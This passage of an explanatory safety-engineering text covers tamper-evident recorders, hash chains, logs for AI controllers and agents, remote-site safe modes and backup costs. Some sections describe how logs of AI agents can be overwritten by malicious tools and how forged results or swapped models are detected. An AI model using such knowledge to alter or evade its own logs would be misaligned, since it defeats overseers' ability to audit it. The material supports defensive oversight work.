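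If an intruder erases the plant's database (its historian), a copy on the far side of a data diode survives. However, most of the copy's data have passed through the controller, so it needs to include a few raw sensor signals for comparison. Many historians save space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last one, which removes the small fluctuations that distinguish a working sensor from a frozen one.

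Aircraft have the most developed independent recorders. Large airliners carry one for flight data and another for cockpit sound. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2014), requires in its design rules that the two be in separate containers, generally as far back in the aircraft as practicable, to reduce the risk from impact and fire. No single electrical failure outside the recorders may disable both. Engineers must also compare the recorded speed, altitude and heading with the pilot's instruments, so that investigators can work out what the pilot saw.

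The cockpit microphone picks up conversation, engine noise, warning sounds and the landing gear moving. Investigators can estimate engine speed from the sound, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). They can use this to check the flight data without relying on the aircraft's own sensors.

Cockpit voice recorders overwrite their oldest audio, and US rules long required only that they keep the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft there. By the time the airline learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had erased the crew's conversation. US investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had also overwritten relevant audio, and at least 14 more since.

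In February 2026, the FAA extended the minimum length of cockpit voice recordings to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, which adds at most about $5,209 to the cost of each recorder. Recorders already kept flight data for longer than voice. The aviation news outlet AIN (2008) described a combined recorder that stored up to 25 hours of flight data.

### Recorder power and the Jeju Air crash

On December 29, 2024, birds struck a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 as it approached Muan in South Korea. The aircraft landed without its landing gear and hit an embankment beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. According to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), both flight recorders stopped at 08:58:50 and captured nothing from the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57.

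The preliminary report does not explain why the recorders stopped, but the leading theory was a loss of electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* notes that the aircraft stopped broadcasting its position at the same time. Gulf News' *South Korea’s deadly Jeju Air crash* reports that the crew disabled a generator that powered the recorders when they shut down the left engine. At least one radio must still have worked, because the crew declared an emergency six seconds after the recorders stopped.

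A battery beside the cockpit voice recorder would probably have kept it recording until the impact. US design rules require one that switches on automatically and lasts about ten minutes, more than twice the missing time. The Korea Times' *Jeju Air crash investigation hits major snag* (2025) reports that the aircraft had no such battery. South Korea requires them only on aircraft introduced since the start of 2018, and Jeju Air leased this one in February 2017.

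Flight data recorders do not need a backup battery under these rules. The Korea Times explains that once an aircraft shuts down, its electronic signals cease, leaving nothing to record. The Jeju crash weakens that argument, because the aircraft flew on for several minutes with a working radio. A battery that powered only the recorder might have added little data, but one that also powered a few sensors could have let it record speed and altitude.

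Investigators had to look for evidence elsewhere. Arab News' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025) reports on an unreleased update from July 2025, in which they found that the crew had shut down the less damaged engine 19 seconds after the bird strike. A source cited the voice recorder, computer data and a switch from the wreckage. A switch stays in position without power, although an impact may move it. But investigators could not learn from a switch why the crew turned back to land from the opposite direction.

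The tank's recorder could fail in a similar way. If it runs on the pump's power supply and has no battery, it will stop as soon as the crew opens the breaker to take over.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Even if a recorder survives, someone may edit its contents afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

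*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *record*ᵢ)

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous fingerprint by ten, add the water level in centimetres, divide by 97 and keep the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

Suppose a recorder logs the tank's level every two hours. The controller should have stopped the pump at 400 centimetres, but the pump ran until an operator stopped it at 440. Somebody later changes the 440 entry to 400 to hide the fault.

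| Time | Original level | Original fingerprint | Level in the altered log | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 240 | 46 | 240 | 46 |
| 2 p.m. | 440 | 27 | 400 | 84 |
| 4 p.m. | 390 | 78 | 390 | 66 |

If the forger changes only the level, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 84 where the log has 27. If the forger also replaces the 27 with 84, the mismatch moves to the 4 p.m. entry, where the calculation now gives 66 instead of 78. The forger can then replace the 78 with 66, which makes the whole log consistent. After that, only someone who kept a copy of the 78 elsewhere can tell that the log has changed.

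This toy function is easy to cheat, since a 2 p.m. level of 343 would also give 27. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints. Its design makes it impractical to find a different record with the same fingerprint.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested hash chains on simulated logs of 10,000 actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with other software. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tampered with in each log, but missed those at the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. It also missed every case in which someone had made two complete versions of the log to show to different people. They then published a fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which exposed all the forgeries in the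 test.

An outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the tank's operator writes the latest fingerprint in a paper log at the end of each eight-hour shift, an intruder can rewrite up to eight hours of records without detection. Sending the fingerprint through a diode every minute reduces this to one minute. An isolated plant can't reach a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A public ledger is more useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to keep the record.

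A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the sensor was stuck at 300, the chain preserves that false reading. An intruder who controls the recorder can also add new false entries with valid fingerprints. Actions that never reached the recorder, such as a command sent along another cable, leave no gap in the chain. The chain's value therefore depends on where the recorder gets its data.

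### Reference copies of programs and settings

Investigators also need to know whether the controller was running the right program. The plant should keep an offline reference copy of the controller's firmware, program, calibration values and settings, such as the tank's two-metre and four-metre limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly recommend maintaining a known good state for systems that include AI, so that operators can recognise when to restore from backup.

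To check the tank's controller, an engineer connects a laptop that normally stays offline, reads out the running program and calculates its fingerprint. If the fingerprint differs from the reference copy's, the engineer compares the two files line by line and might find that the pump now stops at 4.8 metres instead of 4. Timers and counters change constantly, so the comparison has to leave them out. A mismatch may also mean that someone changed a setting with permission but forgot to update the reference copy. If such differences build up, staff will stop treating a mismatch as a warning.

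The program read back from a controller may not be the one it is running. Stuxnet altered the software on engineers' computers so that the engineers could not see its changes to the controllers. Reading the program with a clean laptop avoids that problem, but altered firmware in the controller could still return the old program while running a new one.

A security chip can provide better evidence. As the machine starts, the chip stores fingerprints of the software that loads. When someone requests the fingerprints, the chip signs them together with a new random number supplied by that person, so an intruder cannot reuse an old answer. Sokolov tested a version that also covers the result of an AI system's action. It accepted the correct state and detected a changed model, a reused answer and a forged result. He used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint, so the test did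 not measure how well real hardware would resist an attack. Anyone who relies on such a chip also has to trust its maker.

To rebuild a controller, engineers first save its memory for investigators, then wipe or replace the device. They load the firmware, program and settings from the reference copy and check the fingerprint of each. They then test the controller with its output disconnected, as they would after any manual takeover. They also need the programming software, its licence, the passwords and the right cable, so the plant should store these with the copy.

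A recent copy may already contain an intruder's changes, since attackers can spend months inside a network before they act, as they did in Ukraine. Keeping a dated copy of every approved version lets engineers return to one from before the break-in. For a learned controller, each copy must include the trained neural network and the software that prepares its inputs. Retraining on the same data could produce a network that behaves differently.

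### What to log for an AI controller

Investigators cannot learn from a neural network's program why it issued a command, so they depend more on its log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI an identity distinct from any person's or other machine's. If the AI at the larger tank used an operator's login, investigators could not tell whether the AI or the operator had ordered the pumps to full power.

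*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for complying with the European Union's AI Act, adds the model version and any outside AI services that the system used. The paper concerns hiring software, but a plant also needs to record these details, because a supplier could update a cloud model and change the pump commands without anyone changing anything at the site. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, does not prescribe cryptographic protection for the records.

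An entry for one takeover at the larger tank might look like this:

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 2:05:10 p.m., pump-scheduling AI |
| Model version | Version 12 and its fingerprint |
| Inputs | Level of 8.95 metres, demand forecast, electricity price |
| Command the AI requested | All pumps at full power |
| Command that reached the equipment | Close the inlet valve, from the baseline controller |
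| Measured effect | Level peaked at 9.45 metres |
| Operator override | Shift supervisor turned off the AI at 2:09 p.m. and gave the reason |

Recording both commands lets engineers count how often the baseline controller has to step in. They can also rerun the same model version on the logged inputs and check whether its command matches the logged one. If it does not, the record may be false or the plant may have been running another version. This test is less useful for models with built-in randomness. Sokolov adds that rounding differences in parallel calculations can change the result even with identical inputs.

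*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most AI agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite, and it recommends append-only or tamper-evident storage. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that outside investigators often depend on the AI provider's voluntary cooperation to obtain evidence. A plant that rents its AI can reduce that dependence by keeping its own log where commands enter the site.

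Robotics researchers have proposed similar records. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording a robot's sensors, configuration and controller variables, along with what its behaviour program was doing. Engineers could then replay a failure in three dimensions instead of trying to follow everything live. *AUDITA* (2026) extends the "ethical black box", an earlier proposal for a robot flight recorder, to groups of AI agents. It also tries to determine how much each agent contributed to an accident.

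### Limits of storage and review

The space a log needs depends mainly on whether it includes images. *Boxi* (2025), which describes a sensor unit for robots, reports about 25 gigabytes of data per ten minutes of use, or 3.6 terabytes a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needs 512 bytes per event. At one event a second, a year of the tank's records would take about 16 gigabytes, an amount the robot unit produces in under seven minutes. The recorder added about 48 millionths of a second to each event, far too little to affect a pump.

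A site with many cameras could keep simple readings for years but raw images for only a few days, unless an alarm goes off. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a similar policy for AI developers, who would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs them. It also advises weighing completeness against storage costs and privacy. The default period must be longer than staff usually take to discover a problem, because a 30-day log would have lost the start of an intrusion like the one in Ukraine.

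At five seconds per entry, a person would need 120 hours to read one day of the tank's log, so investigators have to search it instead. The log's format affects how well that works. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of labelled fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers designed both the incidents and the questions, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

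Most routine checks can be automatic. Every night, a computer on the far side of the diode could verify the hash chain, repeat the water balance and list any mismatches for staff to investigate in the morning. It should share no code with the controller.

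## Sites where nobody can reach the controls in time

The crew that took over the example tank was already on site, but people who oversee a spacecraft, an evacuated oil platform or a distant pumping station may need hours or days to reach the controls, if they can reach them at all. The equipment has to stay safe by itself until they can help.

### The time available at a distance

The time budget for the tank's crew compared the time available with the time required. At a remote site, the comparison also has to include the time that messages spend travelling:

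time before harm > signal delay + decision time + time to act

Response time starts when the fault occurs. It includes the signal delay in both directions, because the alarm has to reach people and their command has to get back. If no command can reach the equipment, a crew has to go there, and the response time includes their journey.

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. Suppose an orbiter 12 light-minutes away loses its orientation, so its solar panels turn away from the Sun, and its batteries will last 90 minutes. Controllers need 30 minutes to find the cause, and the spacecraft needs 5 to turn back. That takes

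12 + 30 + 12 + 5 = 59 minutes

and leaves 31. But the controllers get only one attempt. If the command fails, they will learn of it after 71 minutes, and a second 30-minute diagnosis would outlast the batteries.

The table adds two sites on Earth, with travel times chosen for illustration. The first is an oil platform whose crew has left ahead of a three-day storm. Leaking gas there could ignite within 20 minutes. The second is an unstaffed pumping station where sewage overflows into a river 90 minutes after the pumps stop.

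| Site and conditions | Time before harm | Signal delay | Decision | Time to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars orbiter, ground antenna free | 90 minutes | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 minutes to spare |
| Mars orbiter, one-hour wait for an antenna | 90 minutes | 84 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 29 minutes too late |
| Platform, satellite link working | 20 minutes | About a second | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 14 minutes to spare |
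| Platform, satellite dish broken | 20 minutes | No signal | – | Three days, then a flight | Days too late |
| Pumping station, road open | 90 minutes | Seconds | 15 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 minutes to spare |
| Pumping station, road flooded | 90 minutes | Seconds | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | 15 minutes too late |

All three sites satisfy the inequality in good conditions, but faults often happen in bad conditions. A storm that breaks the platform's dish can also damage its pipes, and rain that floods the road also fills the sewer. Operators should therefore test the inequality against the worst conditions they expect, and rely on people only for the problems that still satisfy it.

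Some operations leave people no time to intervene, even in good conditions. A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere. When Mars is more than seven light-minutes away, the spacecraft has landed or crashed before anyone on Earth learns that the descent has begun.

### Safe mode

Nobody can shorten the signal delay to Mars, but engineers can lengthen the time before harm. Most spacecraft have a safe mode for this purpose. The details vary, but a typical sequence is:

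1. Monitoring software or a separate circuit detects a dangerous condition, such as a low battery or a loss of orientation.
2. The computer drops its planned commands and restarts with a minimal program from protected memory. Sometimes a backup computer takes over.
3. The program turns off the instruments and anything else the spacecraft can do without.
4. Simple light sensors guide the spacecraft until its solar panels face the Sun.
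5. The spacecraft transmits slowly through an antenna with a wide beam, which needs no precise aim, and waits for instructions.

This can extend the time available in an emergency from 90 minutes to weeks. It works only if it starts inside the recovery region, while the batteries still hold enough energy for the turn.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Sending the probe a message and getting a reply took about nine hours, but the team had it back on its planned observations by July 7. The mission could tolerate a three-day interruption then, but one during the flyby would have been disastrous, so the team had programmed the probe to restart and carry on if a fault occurred at closest approach. Waiting for instructions after a fault is also the wrong response during an engine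 burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit, because the spacecraft will fly past the planet if its engine stops.

A pumping station can also have a safe mode. If the learned controller fails or its instructions stop arriving, two float switches can start and stop the pumps at fixed levels. The station will use more electricity than usual, but sewage will not overflow.

### Command-loss timers

A spacecraft's software cannot always distinguish a broken receiver from a period when controllers send no commands, because it receives nothing in either case. A command-loss timer limits how long the software waits. Every valid command restarts the countdown. If the count reaches zero, the software treats the lack of commands as a fault and tries other receivers, antennas and orientations in turn.

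The timer has to be longer than any planned silence, but short enough to leave time for the recovery steps:

longest planned silence < timer < time the site can last alone − time for recovery

Mars passes behind the Sun about every 26 months, and controllers usually stop sending commands for around two weeks. If an orbiter can last 60 days alone and needs 10 days to try all its antennas, the timer that starts this search when no commands arrive should run for between 14 and 50 days.

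Voyager 2, a probe that NASA launched in 1977, shows both the danger and the value of these timers. In April 1978 its timer ran out because controllers had not sent a command for a week. The software switched to the backup receiver, which was a spurious actuation. The backup was faulty, and soon after the software switched back, the main receiver failed for good. A week later the timer ran out again and reselected the backup; otherwise the probe would have stayed on the failed receiver. Engineers learned to adjust the radio frequency of their commands to suit the faulty backup, and the mission continued.

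On Earth, a link that drops for ten minutes most weeks would trip a five-minute timer about fifty times a year but would not trip a 30-minute timer. Only commands that carry proof of who sent them should restart the timer. Otherwise, an intruder could keep restarting it with meaningless messages while the real operators were cut off.

### A wrong command to Voyager 2

On July 21, 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometres away, according to the *NASA Mission Update* (2023) from JPL, which operates it. It could no longer send data to Earth or receive ordinary commands, so the controllers could not simply reverse their mistake.

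The probe already had a remedy in its program, which resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was scheduled for October 15, 86 days after the mistake, so it would have happened even if nobody had noticed the fault.

By August 1, NASA had combined several antennas to pick up Voyager 2's carrier signal, the steady radio wave that normally carries its data. The signal was too faint to yield data, but it showed that the probe was working and on course. The controllers decided to try a command at much higher power. JPL warned that this might not work, but a failed attempt would have done little harm, since the October reset would still have followed.

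According to Ahmed (2023), a station in Canberra, Australia, used NASA's highest-power transmitter to send what the agency called an interstellar "shout". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser dates the command to August 2. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited 37 hours to learn the result. Data began to arrive again at 12:29 a.m. Eastern time on August 4, 72 days before the scheduled reset.

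Extra power could help because the probe's antenna picks up commands from a wider area of sky than it sends data to. The width of a dish's beam in degrees is roughly

70 × wavelength / diameter

Voyager 2's dish is 3.7 metres across. It receives commands at a wavelength of about 14 centimetres, in a beam that extends 1.3 degrees on each side of its centre. It sends data at 3.6 centimetres, in a beam that extends only about a third of a degree on each side. When the dish pointed two degrees away from Earth, Earth was a little outside the receiving beam and far outside the transmitting one.

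The episode is good evidence for giving a remote site a recovery step that needs no contact, although the shout restored contact before the reset was needed. It also shows that an authorised operator can send a harmful command over a secure link. One protection is to make risky changes temporary. The probe could hold a new orientation for three days, then return to the old one unless it received a confirming command. Network engineers already use this method when they change a distant router's settings, because a mistake could lock them out.

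### A second communication path

The Voyager controllers had to send a stronger signal over the same path, but sites on Earth can usually have a second path. If two links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime also affects the other, the total rises to about nine and a half hours, and many of those hours will probably fall during storms, when the operator most needs a link.

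Two satellite dishes on the same mast can fall together. A mobile phone link and a landline may run through the same exchange or lose power in the same blackout. An operator therefore has to trace both communication paths to the far end, as with any other independent channel. The second path can be slow, since a few characters are enough to report a high water level or stop a pump. It needs its own battery and antenna and, ideally, a different provider. It also gives intruders another way in, so it should carry as few commands as possible.

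### Passive safety

Some equipment reaches a safe state through gravity, springs or the flow of heat, without power or commands. Engineers call this passive safety. At the example tank, an overflow pipe just below the rim could carry excess water to a drain even if the sensor, controller and float switch all failed. In an offshore oil well, hydraulic pressure holds a valve below the seabed open against a spring. If a storm breaks the hydraulic line, the spring closes the valve. Crews usually close the wells before they evacuate, which is safer because they can check that the valves have closed.

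A nuclear reactor is harder to make passive because it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. For a reactor that has run at power *P*₀ for *T* seconds, a standard approximation of this decay heat, *t* seconds after shutdown, is

*P*(*t*) = 0.066 × *P*₀ × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

An hour after shutdown, a small reactor that has produced 10 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 107 kilowatts, and after a day it produces 47 kilowatts. If 20 tonnes of hot graphite surround the fuel, the graphite absorbs about 34 megajoules for each degree it warms. With no cooling at all, the temperature would rise by about 160°C in the first day and by 300°C in 56 hours. If air drifting past the reactor vessel carried away a steady 50 kilowatts, the temperature would peak after about 19 hours at less than 40°C above its starting point, and no operator would need to act. At Fukushima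 Daiichi Unit 1, whose reactor was more than a hundred times as powerful, the fuel melted about 15 hours after the earthquake.

Passive equipment still needs inspection, since leaves can block an overflow pipe. It also protects only against the hazards its designers considered, so an overflow pipe will not help if someone pours poison into the tank.

### Rules for remote and autonomous reactors

Passive cooling is central to plans for microreactors, which factories could build and ship to remote towns, military bases and disaster areas. SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era* describes them as producing 20 megawatts of electricity or less, about a sixtieth of an AP1000's output. No commercial microreactor is running yet.

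US rules for these reactors are changing quickly. On March 25, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors of all types. It allows smaller staffs and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. On May 1, the agency proposed Part 57 for small, low-risk reactors. An executive order set November 23 as the deadline for the final version. In late October, the agency completed a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major reactor rule change finalised under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then.

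The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, distinguishes three arrangements. In remote monitoring, people outside the site boundary read the plant's data but do not control the reactor. In remote operation, people outside the boundary control the reactor, and the control room can be off site. In autonomous operation, the reactor performs its operating and safety functions without human intervention or outside commands.

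To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The applicant must also show that a severe accident would expose a member of the public to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), even if that person took no protective action. The reactor's power must fall naturally as its temperature rises, and passive systems must be able to remove its heat if the main cooling fails.

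The rules for operators depend on whether anyone has to act to keep the dose below that limit. If so, the NRC would license each operator individually and require a medical examination. If not, a general licence would cover all the operators, and the company would train and test them itself. Either way, operators must be able to assess the plant's condition and start a manual shutdown immediately.

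A remote control room can do that only while its link works. The design requirements limit the harm from losing the link, because the reactor should settle at a safe temperature without commands. They do not specify whether it should shut down at once or keep running. An applicant would have to describe the design features for remote or autonomous operation and submit a plan for the remote operation programme. That plan could require a second link, a person on site with a shutdown button, or a command-loss timer. With a five-minute timer, brief network faults would leave a remote town without power, but with a one-week timer the reactor would run at full power for days with nobody watching. The NRC expects remote and autonomous operation to be a "paradigm shift" for the industry, and has also asked the public whether it should allow such operation at all.

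Canada's general nuclear safety regulations require a licence holder to ensure "the presence of a sufficient number of qualified workers", but don't give a number. This wording leaves more to the review of each licence than the American definitions do. A developer who wants a site with no workers on it would have to explain how workers elsewhere meet this requirement. The Canadian regulator asked for views on greater automation of small reactors in a 2016 discussion paper.

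### How few people a reactor needs

Developers want smaller staffs partly because small reactors sell little power. Staffing one post day and night takes five people, which is one person for every 4 megawatts at a 20-megawatt reactor and one for every 240 megawatts at a 1,200-megawatt plant. Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could let a single licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Ten reactors could then share one post and five people instead of employing fifty.

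The NRC also reports that several companies and other interested parties argued on safety grounds that a reactor that would cause only low radiation doses in an accident should have rules like those for research reactors, matched to its actual risk. Operators can also make an accident worse by taking the wrong action, as they did at Three Mile Island, and a reactor that needs no human action avoids that risk.

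An operator who can watch ten reactors on a normal day may not be able to deal with ten alarms at once. At six minutes per diagnosis, the tenth reactor would wait 54 minutes. The delay hardly matters if all ten are cooling themselves as designed, but it could matter if something unexpected has happened. The NRC accepts that it cannot predict every scenario, so it would let operators depart from their licence conditions in an emergency. To use that authority well, an operator needs time to understand what is happening at a plant that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

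Very small on-site crews have their own problems. The NRC warns that close, isolated groups are prone to groupthink, which can discourage people from objecting to unsafe practices. It suggests that people outside the crew could watch by video for signs of impairment. The agency also does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these sites, so fewer outsiders would be there to notice a bad habit.

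Mass production adds the risk of common-cause failure. The agency's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, and the rule encourages standard designs and operating programmes. Hundreds of reactors could therefore have the same software defect.

The case for fewer operators is strong where an analysis shows that radiation doses stay within the limit even if nobody acts, and tests on the built reactor confirm that the passive cooling works. But a town that depends on the reactor for winter heat also needs a second heat source, and somebody who can start it, in case the reactor shuts down safely but stays off.

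### Overseeing a site without letting intruders in

The link that lets operators correct a faulty controller remotely can also let an intruder send it commands. Cutting the link keeps the intruder out but also stops operators from using it. At a staffed plant, someone can still walk to the equipment, but at a remote site nobody is there to correct the controller.

Part 57 would let a reactor adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. Current rules do not permit this. An intruder who forged those signals could make the output swing up and down. The NRC would require measures to keep such changes from threatening safe operation, such as automatic limits or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in at once. Automatic limits inside the plant are the better protection against forged signals, because a remote overseer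 may depend on the same compromised network.

Operators can give up some control to reduce the risk:

| Arrangement | What people can do from a distance | What an intruder on the link could do |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data only, through a data diode | Watch, and send a crew | Block or falsify the data |
| Outgoing data and a separate stop command | Watch, and shut the equipment down | Also stop the equipment, after forging the command |
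| Full control, but only while someone on site turns a key | Anything while the key is turned | Anything during that time, with stolen login details |
| Full control over an encrypted link | Anything at any time | Anything at any time, with stolen login details |
| No link | Nothing | Nothing |

Outgoing data suit a site where harm would take a long time to occur and a crew is nearby. The stop command suits a reactor or a fuel tank, where an unnecessary shutdown is a nuisance but a late one could be a disaster. It suits a waterworks less well because people depend on the pumps. The key protects a site that somebody visits for maintenance, but it is useless in an emergency when nobody is there. A spacecraft has to rely on encrypted full control because no crew can visit it and cutting the link would end the mission.

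For most unstaffed sites on Earth, the best combination is probably a data diode, a stop command on a separate path, and an on-site backup that can hold a safe state for longer than a crew takes to arrive. The backup must not accept changes to its settings over either path. Encrypting the line, as CI Fortify advises for scattered sites, also makes sense, but it does not help against an intruder who is already in the control room's computers.

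Under an NRC proposal, a reactor applicant that wants to do without a dedicated physical security programme would have to show that an attack could not push radiation doses above a set limit, even if operators could do nothing. A reactor that passes this test can go unsupervised for a while without endangering the public. Operators of other sites could apply the same test by assuming that the link is down, the crew cannot travel and an intruder is commanding the controller.

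A site that fails this test needs a crew there before anyone cuts the link. A water company with forty pumping stations and six crews should send the crews first to the stations that would overflow soonest. It can disconnect those stations once the crews arrive, and should leave a station unattended only if its local backup can last until a crew is free.

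## What the backups cost operators

A water company that gives each of its forty pumping stations a local backup has to buy forty sets of equipment, test them every year and train people to use them. It may never get a return on this spending, because most of the backups will never be needed. The best public cost figures come from the nuclear industry, whose US regulator compares the costs and benefits of its rules.

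### Equipment and licensing

In 1984 the NRC required reactor owners to add equipment, independent of the main trip system, in case the control rods did not drop when they should. Depending on the reactor, this equipment stops the turbine and starts an emergency water supply, trips the reactor by a second route, or stops the pumps that circulate water through the core. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) compares the expected cost at 102 reactors with the outcome.

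| Cost | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Design, installation, operation and maintenance | $142 million | $142 million |
| Replacement power after spurious trips | $212 million | $24 million |
| Total | $354 million | $166 million |

The first row is the same in both columns, so the agency probably reused its estimate instead of collecting the plants' bills. The estimate comes to $1.4 million per reactor, or roughly three times that in today's money. Such costs were hard to estimate beforehand. An early NRC estimate for a proposed set of requirements ranged from $1 million to $43 million per plant, and NRC staff thought the equipment vendors' estimates were generally too high.

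Replacing a whole protection system costs far more. Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is doing so for $167 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. It will be the first operating US plant to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported in January that crews would install the digital control rooms during refuelling outages. The Department of Energy's *DOE Awards $50 Million in Cost-Share with Exelon Generation* (2021) announced $50 million in federal funding toward the cost.

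The Limerick project still includes a separate diverse protection system, which will run on the plant's ordinary control computers (Schumacher, 2024, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*). The $167 million is the cost of the whole project, so it does not show how much the diversity adds.

*Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2020) describes a US plant that began replacing a safety system in the 2000s. The work took more than ten years and cost more than $200 million, nearly a tenth of what the reactor had originally cost to build. Hunton and colleagues write that the project's "chilling effect" was still discouraging other plants from upgrading two decades later.

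### Testing, staff and lost output

Keeping old equipment is expensive too. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, report that worries about shared digital defects led some nuclear operators to postpone upgrades and maintain their analog systems, while suppliers disappeared and spare parts ran short. Backups built from relays or magnetic cores have the same problem. Hunton and colleagues count test labour and the cost of holding spare parts among the savings from going digital. They altered the financial figures in the public version of their study to protect the plant owner's information, so it does not give a real total.

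Staff costs are easier to estimate. Staffing one post day and night takes five people, who at $100,000 a year each cost $500,000 whether or not anything goes wrong. Most sites train their existing staff instead. If ten people each spend one eight-hour shift a quarter practising manual operation, the training takes 320 hours a year and costs about $19,000 at $60 an hour. Drills that interrupt production cost more. So do disconnections, during which staff carry data by hand and the isolated systems miss security patches.

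The NRC put the cost of replacement power at $500,000 a day and assumed that an unnecessary trip lasts two to six days, so each one costs $1 million to $3 million. The $24 million in the table therefore equals the cost of 8 to 24 unnecessary trips across the 102 reactors.

The best-documented industrial case is the 2019 attack on Norsk Hydro, an aluminium company that ran many plants by hand in response. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* put the year's loss at 650–750 million Norwegian kroner and recorded 187 million in insurance compensation so far. Hydro later estimated the total loss at about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million.

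That sum includes lost sales and the cost of restoring thousands of computers, so manual work accounts for only part of it. Hydro (2019) attributed most of the first week's loss to lost margins and volumes in the pressing division, where manual work was hardest. Being unable to work by hand therefore seems to have cost Hydro more than the manual work did.

### When the backup causes the harm

A backup adds wiring, software and procedures that can themselves go wrong. In October 2000, restoring power to the backup trip instruments at a US reactor set off the trip system, according to an NRC event report. The reactor was already shut down with its rods in, so the trip was only a nuisance. No rods moved, but the trip sent extra water into the reactor and operators had to let some out.

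NRC's *Issue 8* reports that reviews of events from 1969 to 1980 found a high rate of unnecessary emergency water injections, particularly at reactors from two manufacturers. Besides causing disruption, repeated false injections may make operators too quick to switch off one that is needed.

Protective equipment can also kill workers. In July 1998, electricians at the Energy Department's laboratory in Idaho were switching off power for maintenance when a fire-suppression system filled the building with carbon dioxide without sounding an alarm. One worker died and several others were injured. The crew had disabled the system through its electronic controls but had not physically blocked the gas. Anyone who maintains a backup needs a way to lock it out without relying on its electronics, and a written reminder to put it back in service afterwards.

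Confusion over which system is in command can be worse than having only one system. On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally triggered the automatic mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. Either the crew or the autopilot could probably have flown the aircraft safely alone, but it pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

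A milder version could happen at the example tank if the float switch cut the pump's power and an operator, seeing only that the pump had stopped, assumed a fault and bypassed the switch to restart it. A lamp labelled "stopped by float switch" would prevent this for a few dollars. Larger plants need an equally clear display of which system is in control, and one agreed way to transfer control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

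The least visible burden on operators is the skill they lose while the controller does their work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

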